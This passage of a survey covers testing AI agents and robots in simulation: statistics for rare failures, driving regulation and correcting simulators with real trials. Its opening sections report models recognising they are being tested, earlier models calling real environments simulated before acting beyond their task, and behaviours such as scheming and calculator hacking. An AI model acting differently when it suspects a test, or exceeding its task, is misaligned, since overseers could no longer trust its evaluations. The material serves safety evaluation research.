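| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Conventional tests were often obvious from their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork. In a simulated chat, the model replies to a real conversation, so little in it suggests a test.

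A coding agent also reads the simulated results of its commands. In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so some of the gap between it and Astra may reflect how readily Astra mentions tests. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative for this reason, but the judge was a different model, and the question here is whether Astra itself noticed. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness doesn't explain its advantage, though unstated awareness still could.

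Astra recognised that it was being tested much more often in artificial tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this in 41–51% of Astra's runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking actions outside their task.

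Another approach is to make artificial tests harder to recognise. Ivanov reports building tests for scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) that were indistinguishable from production data.

### Public conversations and other companies' models

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of the models' behaviour were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a behaviour 63.9% of the time.

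The graders normally read a model's private reasoning when they look for dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't see it. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two models, examined the errors more closely, and reported less favourable results in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as calculator hacking, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This isn't surprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

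The same post applies the method to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly measure general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The post has no real rates for the other companies' models, so it can't show whether the forecasts were accurate for them. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to test public data against their own traffic.

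### Failures too rare to sample

A random sample of conversations will usually miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit reliably detects anything that appears at least ten times, this rules out any new behaviour that occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies. In a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 3,000 times a day.

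Evaluators can look for rarer failures by choosing riskier conversations and then correcting their estimates for that choice. But old conversations may not elicit failures that depend on new abilities, because users had no reason to ask the old model for things it couldn't do.

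## Testing for dangerous behaviour in simulation

Failures that are too rare to show up in a random sample of ordinary use are easier to find in a simulator. An evaluator can make dangerous situations as common as she likes, and nobody gets hurt when the agent handles one badly. The situations she should simulate depend on whether she wants to know how the agent can fail or how often it will. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls the search for individual failures falsification, and treats estimating the probability of failure as a separate task.

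### Failures and clean runs

If a simulated warehouse robot drives into a person who steps out from behind a shelf, the evaluator can rebuild the scene with a dummy, run the real robot slowly and see whether it stops. If the robot hits the dummy, the danger is real, however crude the simulator was, and if it stops, the evaluator has lost only the afternoon spent on the test.

If the simulated robot never hits anyone, the tester has no particular scene to rebuild. The robot may be safe, or the simulator may leave out something that would cause a failure, such as a shiny floor that confuses the camera.

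She also needs a great many clean runs to show that failures are rare. If the robot fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, she needs enough runs that a robot with exactly that failure rate would get through all of them only 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 29,956.

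An approximation is 3/p. If one of the runs fails, she needs about 47,000 in total. By the same arithmetic, showing that a driving system has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. In February 2026, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reported a total of nearly 200 million driverless miles (Waymo, 2026).

Simulated runs are much easier to collect than real ones, but 30,000 of them put an upper bound only on the failure rate inside the simulator. If the simulator reproduces one in five of the real failures, a simulated rate just below 1 in 10,000 means a real rate of almost 1 in 2,000. Collecting more simulated runs doesn't help determine whether the simulator reproduces one in five real failures or nine in ten.

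### Searching for failures

Random testing spends nearly all its runs on uneventful situations. An adaptive search uses the results so far to decide what to try next. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the conditions around the agent, such as sensor noise and the movements of pedestrians. It earns a reward for causing a crash or coming close to one, and loses some for using unlikely conditions. Among all the sequences of disturbances x₁, …, x_T that end in a crash, it looks for the one with the highest value of

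Σ_t log p(x_t),

where p(x_t) is the probability of a disturbance in ordinary use. Without this term, the algorithm might throw ten pedestrians in front of the car at once, which would teach the developers very little.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied this method to a commercial self-driving truck system, along with a second method that trains a diffusion model to generate conditions that lead to failure. Earlier demonstrations had used simple academic driving programs, which are presumably easier to break. Both methods found rare failures where ordinary random testing had found none. The paper then looked for patterns of sensor noise shared by many of the failures. Such a pattern can help engineers find a fault in the truck's perception that they might miss by watching the crashes one at a time.

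An adaptive search is also good at finding the simulator's errors, for the same reason that training inside a model exploits them. If pedestrians occasionally appear from nowhere in a learned simulator, a search for crashes will soon find many that depend on this error. Real trials can rule these out, but the remaining crashes still don't show how often the agent would crash in reality, because 200 crashes found overnight may all be versions of one situation that almost never occurs.

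### Recovering the failure rate

Importance sampling can turn deliberately dangerous tests into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. When the evaluator used it to compare policies, the environment's probabilities cancelled because only the agent changed. Here the agent stays the same and she changes the conditions, so the agent's probabilities cancel. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of conditions x, and q(x) is their probability in her tests, the estimate from N runs is

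P̂ = (1/N) Σ_i 1[run i fails] · p(x_i)/q(x_i).

The importance sampling estimate is unbiased if the proposal distribution q gives nonzero probability to every condition in which the agent fails, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) explains.

Suppose a delivery van's driving software crashes only when there is fog and a pedestrian steps into the road. Each happens on 1% of drives, independently of the other, so the crash rate is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator simulates 1,000 drives and makes each happen half the time. About 250 drives have both and end in a crash. Each of these crashes has a weight of

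(0.01 × 0.01)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0004,

so the estimate is 250 × 0.0004/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 5.5% of that figure. Ordinary random testing would need 3.3 million drives to be as precise. The estimate also depends on her figures for fog and pedestrians. If fog really occurs on 2% of drives, the true crash rate is twice her estimate.

Suppose a sensor fault also occurs on one drive in 5,000 and always causes a crash. The true crash rate is then about 3 in 10,000. If the evaluator doesn't know about the fault and leaves it at its ordinary frequency, there is an 82% chance that none of her 1,000 drives will include it. In that case, her estimate will still be about 1 in 10,000, with the same small standard error. If the fault occurs once, on a clear day with no pedestrian, that single crash has a weight of 3.9 and raises the estimate to about 40 in 10,000.

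*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) likewise warns that the method can fail when q covers the relevant conditions poorly. The evaluator rarely knows in advance which conditions are relevant, so several methods try to learn q. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) builds on one of these, the cross-entropy method, which starts from ordinary conditions and keeps the runs that came closest to failure. It then shifts q towards the conditions in those runs and repeats with a stricter definition of "close". Once failures are common, the evaluator runs a final batch and reweights it. The paper notes that the estimates become less stable when failures fall into several separate groups, as they do with the fog and the sensor fault.

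Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes this as a sequence of nested events, the last of which is the failure itself. For a van approaching a pedestrian, with "gap" as the smallest distance between them,

P(crash) = P(gap < 3 m) × P(gap < 2 m | gap < 3 m) × P(gap < 1 m | gap < 2 m) × P(crash | gap < 1 m).

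If each of the four factors is 0.1, the crash rate is 1 in 10,000, but the evaluator only has to estimate probabilities of 1 in 10. After each stage, she makes small changes to the runs that reached it and sees which new runs get closer to a crash. With 1,000 runs per stage, the standard error would be about 19% of the estimate if the runs were independent. In practice it is larger, because many runs are variations on the same few. Plain random testing would need about 280,000 runs to reach 19%. The staged method would probably miss the sensor fault too, because the fault causes a crash without any near misses first.

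With a language model, the evaluator can make harmful replies more common by changing the model itself. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from an altered version of the model that is more likely to produce harmful text. It weights each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. Ideally, the altered model makes every kind of harmful reply more likely by a similar factor. Suppose the original model rarely gives dangerous advice but is polite when it does, while the altered model is nearly always crude. The few polite harmful replies in the sample would have very large weights, and a sample without any would make the original model look much safer than it is.

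### A hand near the red block

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* found that generated video ranked robot policies well, and also used the video to look for unsafe actions. The researchers generated images, each paired with a request, for a robot working at a table. Gemini 2.5 Pro then kept only the pairs in which the scene contained a hazard, the robot needed both the image and the request to act safely, and something about the situation was ambiguous. "Pick up the bottle", for example, is ambiguous if there are two bottles and one is unsafe to handle.

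The researchers wanted cases in which the danger depends on how the robot moves. They weren't interested in requests that are obviously dangerous, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, since a separate filter could refuse those without simulating anything.

In one such case, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was in the scene. The policy that had done best in ordinary tests moved the gripper towards the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without moving a pair of scissors out of the way, which could have broken the screen. The researchers then recreated the scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

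The reproductions are good evidence that these two dangers are real. They don't give a detection rate, because the study doesn't report how many scenes the researchers tried or how many simulated dangers failed to appear on the real robot. To measure one, an evaluator would need scenes in which the real robot is known to act unsafely. If the unsafe behaviour also appeared in simulation in 40 of 50 such scenes, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%.

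Both cases also suit this simulator fairly well. The video model has trouble with contact, but an evaluator can see the danger to the hand from the gripper's path before the gripper touches it. A hazard that depends on friction, such as a full glass slipping from the gripper, would be harder to simulate. Since each run lasts only eight seconds, the video can't show the robot leaving a knife near the edge of the table and knocking it off a minute later.

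### Simulated tools with simulated dangers

ToolEmu, published in 2023, tested language model agents for dangerous behaviour. GPT-4 simulated the tools, such as a bank account manager or a smart lock, so the developers didn't have to build them. In an adversarial mode, GPT-4 also set up situations where the agent was likely to make a harmful mistake. Another language model then reviewed the finished run and judged whether the agent had acted safely.

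Human reviewers concluded that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would also be failures in the real world. That is accurate enough for a list of possible failures, since somebody can check each one before the developers act on it. The figure doesn't show how many real failures ToolEmu missed.

The safest agent failed in 23.9% of the tests, according to the automatic judge. The developers chose the 144 test cases for their potential for harm, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the agent would fail in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, they would have needed to know how common each situation is. Those frequencies were easy to invent for the foggy drives, but they are very hard to find out for situations such as an ambiguous request to transfer money.

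OpenAI's tool simulator avoids this problem by starting from real coding tasks, and it has more information to work from than ToolEmu, which relied on descriptions of the tools. Its results are closer to how often models misbehave in real use, but few ordinary tasks offer much opportunity for serious harm. Invented hazards would reveal more new kinds of failure, though models are more likely to recognise an invented scene as a test.

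### Traffic that doesn't react

Self-driving companies can test new software in recordings of millions of real situations, but the other cars in a recording will repeat what they originally did, whatever the new software does.

Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 20 metres per second, with another car 25 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software brakes at 5 metres per second squared. In the recording, the driver behind had no reason to slow down, so that car keeps its speed and hits the test car after 3.2 seconds. A real driver who braked equally hard after a one-second delay would have stopped with five metres to spare. The recording can also make the new software look too safe. Suppose an oncoming driver slowed down because the original car had started to turn. If the new software waits and turns late, the gap will still be there, but a real driver would probably have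 kept going.

UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, counts playback of recorded traffic as open-loop testing because the traffic doesn't respond to the car. In the open-loop robot tests, it was the robot's actions that were fixed in advance. The regulation's closed-loop tests use simulated road users that respond to the car. This removes the false collisions that occur because recorded traffic can't react, but the evaluator now needs a model of how people drive. If that model makes drivers too considerate, the tests will miss collisions that would happen on real roads.

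In an early example of testing new software on past events, Waymo researchers led by John Scanlon reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from in and around Chandler, Arizona, for a 2021 study. They then simulated Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash in the 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes in the 39 where it replaced the other driver.

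These results are impressive, but the sample contains only situations in which people had crashed, so it can show which of those deaths the software might have prevented but not which new crashes it might cause. Software that sometimes stopped the car abruptly for a plastic bag, causing a rear-end collision, could still have a perfect score. The reconstruction also can't establish how the other driver would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

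In February 2026 Waymo introduced a world model for driving, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and lidar readings, which are distances measured with laser pulses. Genie 3 learned from a huge range of videos, so Waymo's model can produce scenes that its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can edit a scene with a written instruction or change the route of a recorded drive. When the route changes, the model generates the views that the car's cameras did not record. Methods that only reconstruct a scene from recorded images tend to fail on a new route because they lack those views.

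Waymo gives the example of a car that yielded and asks whether it could safely have driven more confidently. The model can generate what the cameras would have seen from the car's new position. But whether the other car would have braked depends on things the recording may not show, such as whether its driver was looking at a phone. Engineers can control how other road users behave in the simulation, so they could test both an attentive driver and a distracted one. This would show whether the result depends on the driver's attention, but not whether the real driver was paying attention.

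Waymo's announcement illustrates these abilities with videos but gives no figures for how well simulated outcomes match real ones. The British company Wayve also has a driving world model, GAIA-3, which *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* cites as a complementary example of editing scenes to test safety. A useful check of either model would be to stage the same situation on a test track and in the simulator, then compare when the car brakes and how close it comes to a collision, though this is impossible for events such as tornadoes, which can't be staged on a track.

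### Rules for credible simulators

Vehicle regulation already uses comparisons of this kind. According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), three UN regulations now accept virtual tests as evidence for approving a vehicle if physical tests at the same facility confirm the results. The paper's own platform combines physical and virtual testing by connecting a real vehicle, including its brakes and tyres, to a simulation with virtual road users such as pedestrians.

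Annex 5 of Regulation 171 sets out what a manufacturer should show about its simulator. The manufacturer describes the simulator's purpose, assumptions and known limitations, then compares simulated and real performance on measures such as detection rates, speeds over time or the moment the car starts to brake. The scenarios compared should be varied enough to give confidence in the simulator's results for other scenarios. An independent assessor audits the documents and may run tests. If the virtual and physical results differ too much, the assessor may ask for either test to be repeated, and the manufacturer has to explain the difference.

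Under the annex, the manufacturer justifies an accuracy tolerance that suits the test, rather than meeting a single threshold. If a simulated car travelling at 20 metres per second starts braking up to 0.2 seconds too early, it stops up to four metres before the point where the real car would. This hardly matters if the simulated car stops 30 metres from a pedestrian, but if it stops three metres away, the real car could hit the pedestrian. The annex therefore calls for manufacturers to estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's results and add safety margins where necessary.

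This flexibility makes sense, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the manufacturer and the assessor. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises similar European Commission rules for driverless vehicles as general and qualitative. It also argues that existing frameworks are designed for single models, while a driving simulator combines many. A camera model and a traffic model might each pass when tested alone and still give misleading results together.

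The newest rules, which a UN forum approved on 24 June 2026, cover self-driving vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One version, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries in the relevant agreement six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The other version belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China.

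*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. But the drafting group's Japanese co-chair explained that the rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, written for the simulation company rFpro, London adds that the draft prescribes no particular level of fidelity and calls for quality in proportion to the risk.

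Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by a company that sells software for measuring coverage, quotes a paragraph of the rules under which assessors also judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. Coverage here means how fully the tests represent the situations the vehicle will face, so a million simulated miles on empty motorways would add little. Because assessors judge the tests together, a manufacturer could use track tests for the situations its simulator handles badly.

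In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on ISO/PAS 34506, a new standard for assessing whole virtual test environments. It covers how well the environment performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application under Regulation 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. ISO says the standard excludes the validation of individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, so manufacturers still need other evidence for those. Wayve's policy lead welcomed the standard and hoped it would expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

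Rules like these may be especially hard to apply to learned world models because developers retrain them often. Annex 5 of Regulation 171 recommends keeping every version of a simulator that produced data for certification, but it also lets manufacturers carry over results from earlier credibility assessments. Carrying over results is reasonable if the only change is a new road map, but riskier if the model has been retrained. Retraining left most versions of Singh's walking-robot model unable to produce policies that could make the robot walk, even though their short-term predictions had improved.

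## Correcting a simulator with a small number of real trials

Vehicle regulators compare simulated and physical tests to decide whether to trust a simulator. An evaluator can also use the same comparison to correct the simulator's results. She runs the policy a few dozen times in reality and again in the simulator from the same starting conditions, then calculates the average of the real result minus the simulated one. She adds that difference to the average of many simulated runs.

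An evaluator can use real trials to correct a simulator without resetting the real environment. Each trial can start from whatever conditions arise, as long as the evaluator records them well enough to set up the simulator in the same way.

### The paired estimate

Let Y_i be the result of real trial i (1 for success, 0 for failure) and S_i the result of the simulated run from the same start. The evaluator has n such pairs. She also has N further simulated runs with results S′_j, whose starting conditions come from the same distribution. The corrected estimate is

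Ĵ = (1/N) Σ_j S′_j + (1/n) Σ_i (Y_i − S_i).

On average, the first term equals E[S] and the second equals E[Y] − E[S], so their sum equals E[Y], the policy value J, however inaccurate the simulator is. The doubly robust estimator has a similar form, with importance weights on the correction.

The two terms come from separate runs, so their variances add:

Var(Ĵ) = Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n.

With enough simulated runs, the variance they contribute is negligible. An estimate from the real trials alone would have a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the simulator helps if Var(Y − S) is smaller than Var(Y).

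Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of a very large number of simulated runs, and 100 paired trials turn out as follows.

| | Simulator succeeds | Simulator fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reality succeeds | 51 | 5 |
| Reality fails | 15 | 29 |

From the same 100 starting conditions, the agent succeeds 56 times in reality and 66 times in the simulator, so the simulator overestimates its success rate by ten points. Subtracting ten points from the agent's usual simulated success rate of 70% gives a corrected estimate of 60%. This is higher than the 56% from the real trials alone because the agent did slightly worse than usual in the simulator from these conditions, which suggests that they were harder than average.

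The difference Y − S is −1 in 15 of the 100 trials, +1 in 5 and 0 in the other 80. Its variance is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19, which gives a standard error of √(0.19/100), or 0.044. The real results alone have a variance of 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246 and a standard error of 0.050. Matching the corrected estimate's precision without the simulator would take 100 × 0.246/0.19, or about 130, real trials, so the simulator saves about 30 real trials.

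If there were only ten disagreements, and the simulator succeeded in all of them, the bias would still be ten points and the estimate still 60%. But the variance of the difference would fall to 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, and the simulator would be worth about 174 extra trials.

### Agreement trial by trial

Developers of robot simulators usually report the correlation between real and simulated success rates across several policies. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time both in reality and in the simulator, which gives a correlation of 1. For the middle policy, the simulated result of each trial could still be independent of the real one. The two results would then differ in half of the paired trials on average, and the variance of their difference would be 0.5, twice that of the real results. Correcting the simulator's estimate with these differences would make it less precise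 than an estimate from the real trials alone.

The simulated rate of 50% would be exactly right in this case, but the evaluator couldn't know that for a new policy. The robot video model of Tu and colleagues had a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, and that figure would be the same if the simulated successes had occurred in different sessions from the real ones. Their model also needs the recorded actions of a real run, so it couldn't supply the many extra simulated runs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise cautions that the Veo study's results don't demonstrate reliable predictions of individual episodes.

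An evaluator can limit the damage from a weak simulator by applying only part of the correction:

Ĵ = Ȳ + β(S̄′ − S̄),

where Ȳ and S̄ are the averages over the paired trials and S̄′ is the average over the extra simulated runs. With β = 1 this is the estimate above, and with β = 0 it ignores the simulator. Statisticians call S a control variate, a quantity that varies along with the one of interest and whose average is easier to find. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best β for robot tests. With unlimited simulated runs, it is Cov(Y, S)/Var(S), and the variance becomes

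Var(Ĵ) = (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results trial by trial. With only N extra simulated runs, N/(N + n) multiplies ρ². The table applies both versions to 100 paired trials with the same success rates as before.

| Disagreements | ρ | Worth in real trials, β = 1 | Worth in real trials, best β |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10, all in one direction | 0.81 | 274 | 290 |
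| 15 one way, 5 the other | 0.60 | 130 | 155 |
| About 48, results unrelated | 0 | 52 | 100 |

Luo and colleagues found both extremes in practice. In one test, a driving simulator reconstructed real drives through intersections and measured the car's closest distance to another vehicle. The simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995. Together, 138 real drives paired with their reconstructions and 781 extra simulated drives were as informative as 807 real drives. But the same policy drove the car in both the real and simulated drives, so the simulated car was unlikely to leave the recorded path. The simulator might be less accurate for a new policy.

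In the other test, a four-legged robot had to walk at a commanded speed. The correlation between simulated and real error was 0.07, and using 200 pairs with 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training the model left fewer pairs for the estimate, so the variance fell by only 6%.

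In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the same idea in statistics for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine-learning predictions. They call the average difference the rectifier, and trace the formula to the "difference estimator" used in surveys. *PPI++* (2023) added the adjustable weight and claimed an estimate never worse than one from the trusted data alone.

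That promise holds only with plenty of data, because the evaluator estimates β from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed results, the weighted correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.10 for 100. The usual confidence interval can also be too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled examples and a correlation of 0.81, it contained the true value only 87% of the time. One remedy is to choose β using half of the pairs, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

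### Savings on a real robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the method on an arm that picked up toy food and other kitchen objects. The researchers made 3D models of about 120 real objects, each from a single photograph, and took up to 2,100 other virtual objects from an existing collection. Each estimate used 60 paired trials, scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit.

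For each real starting position, the researchers ran the simulator 20 times with the object slightly moved and averaged the scores. Averaging helps because even a perfect simulator can't predict the luck in a single run. Suppose half the starting positions give a 90% chance of success and half give 10%. A perfect simulator run once from each position would disagree with the real result 18% of the time, and 100 pairs of real and simulated runs would give an estimate as precise as 139 real trials. Averaging many simulated runs from each position would cut the variance of the difference between real and simulated scores from 0.18 to 0.09, making the estimate as precise as 278 real trials.

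The researchers tested a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and π0, a general robot policy they had trained further on seven objects.

| Policy | ρ | Variance of real scores | Variance of difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

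In the last row, π0 had an average real score of 0.98, so it made very few mistakes for the simulator to predict. Paired correction may therefore save the fewest real trials with policies that are nearly good enough to deploy.

Based on the variances alone, 60 pairs should give about as much precision as 115 real trials for the tomato policy, a saving of nearly half. The researchers saved less because they used 90% intervals that are valid for small samples and any distribution of scores. For each possible average m, their method starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on whether the results will be higher or lower than m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the wealth has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The method discards every m for which the wealth reaches 10, and the remaining values form the interval. These guarantees make the intervals wider, especially because differences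 can range from −1 to 1, while scores range only from 0 to 1.

The study's weak point is that the extra objects came from a different collection. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.77 on the extra ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, below the average real score of 0.825. If the extra objects were harder, that estimate is too low for the objects the researchers wanted to represent.

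### What random selection guarantees

Random selection ensures that the paired trials represent all the conditions in the larger set, including those nobody thought to record. Suppose a simulator is accurate in daylight but overestimates performance by 20 points at night, and half of all runs happen at night. The average bias is 10 points, and random pairs would show this, within sampling error. If the evaluator ran real trials only in daylight, she would find no bias and make no correction, however many trials she ran.

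The correction is also specific to the policy it was measured on. In the earlier database example, the world model estimated the old policy's success rate at 0.904, but the true rate was 0.817, so the correction is −0.087. The candidate policy writes four times as often, and applying the same correction to it lowers the model's estimate from 0.665 to 0.578. The true value is 0.434, so more than half the error remains.

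Changing the task or the environment can have the same effect, so the evaluator needs new pairs after each substantial change, and a few may not be enough. With 100 pairs from before the change and 100 from after, each as variable as in the first example, the estimated shift in bias would have a standard error of about 0.06, so even a shift of 0.10 could go unnoticed.

She also needs new pairs if she uses the old ones to improve the simulator, because a simulator tuned to certain trials will look more accurate on those trials than on others. *R2S-Eval* (2026) calibrates a simulator of a two-armed robot, then compares 20 real trials per task with 200 simulated ones. The largest remaining gap between the two was 7.0 points. With so few real trials, the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

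### Choosing the real trials and when to stop

If the evaluator knows where the simulator tends to be wrong, she can run more of her real trials there. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show how to do this without biasing the estimate. Each case x gets a simulated run and, with probability q(x), a real one. The estimate is the average of

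S + (Y − S) · 1[real trial]/q(x),

so a real trial counts for more if it was unlikely to take place. The best q(x) is proportional to the square root of the simulator's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose half the cases involve soft objects, where the simulator gets 40% of results wrong, and half involve rigid ones, where it gets 2.5% wrong. The square roots of these error rates are 0.63 and 0.16, so the evaluator should run real trials on soft objects four times as often. For the same precision, she would need about 26% fewer real trials than if every case were equally likely to get one, provided that real trials are a small share of all cases. If she has misjudged where the simulator fails, the estimate is noisier but still unbiased, as long as every case has some chance of a real trial.

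The same paper gives the best overall share of real trials. With equal probabilities it is

q = √[ (c_S/c_Y) · E[(Y − S)²] / (Var(Y) − E[(Y − S)²]) ],

where c_S and c_Y are the costs of a simulated and a real run. In the example with 20 disagreements, if a real trial costs $10 and a simulated one costs a cent, she should run about one real trial for every 15 simulated runs.

Another approach predicts real results from other real results. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera angle. After each trial, a statistical model predicted the robot's score for every combination of these factors and chose the next trial to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. Over 2,331 real trials on three tasks, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 compared with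 random testing. The method is good for finding a policy's weak spots, but its estimate of the overall average depends on the model's predictions, and simply averaging the chosen trials could give a biased result.

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) use simulators to decide how much weight to give each real result. Before each trial, a group of simulators bets on whether the result will be above or below the current estimate, and a larger bet gives the result more weight. If the simulators have no predictive power, they have at most a 5% chance of ending with 20 times their starting wealth, so growing wealth is evidence that they are useful. The method doesn't remove bias, and the weights can add some. In a test with a real robot arm, most groups of simulators did better than a plain average in later rounds, but the 90 test samples overlapped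 heavily because all came from the same 119 trials.

Stopping early can also save trials, but ordinary intervals don't allow for it. An evaluator who checks a 95% interval after every ten trials and stops as soon as it excludes 60% has about a 19% chance of wrongly rejecting a true rate of 60% within 100 trials. The betting intervals used by Badithela and colleagues avoid this problem because the limit on wealth applies at every step. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a test for comparing robot policies and notes that recent methods for combining real and simulated trials don't address such comparisons.

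### Language agents

Paired correction could work well for simulated customers. A company could have an agent handle 100 randomly chosen problems with real people, have it handle the same 100 problems with simulated customers, and use the difference in results to correct the results of thousands of other simulated conversations.

The size and direction of the correction may depend heavily on the task. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents working on the hardest group of tasks never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On a group of moderate tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. A correction estimated from the moderate tasks would lower the score by 21 points, but the score on the hardest tasks needs to rise by about 31. An evaluator could instead correct each group separately, as *Stratified Prediction-Powered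 Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) does with automatic ratings of language models.

In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) study simulators trained on conversations that were labelled after they ended, for example by whether the customer became angry. The label contains information about what happened later in the conversation, including what the old agent did. The researchers prove that this biases the simulator, and that the variance of the evaluation can grow geometrically when the agent is new.

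*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a company can skip many real tests if it only wants to know which of several agents is best. Running only the tasks that earlier agents had passed 30–70% of the time cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the ranking. Predictions of absolute scores got worse when the software around the model changed, so this method isn't suitable for checking whether an agent meets a safety requirement.

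### When even a few real trials are too dangerous

Paired trials reveal little about rare harm. Suppose an agent does serious damage in one real run in 1,000 but only one simulated run in 10,000. There is about a 90% chance that 100 pairs will include no damage in either the real or the simulated runs. Every difference would then be zero, so the formula would leave the simulated rate unchanged and give the correction a standard error of zero. Yet 100 real trials without damage are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a real rate of up to 3%. Luo and colleagues also warn that their method estimates averages and may miss safety problems that arise only in certain conditions.

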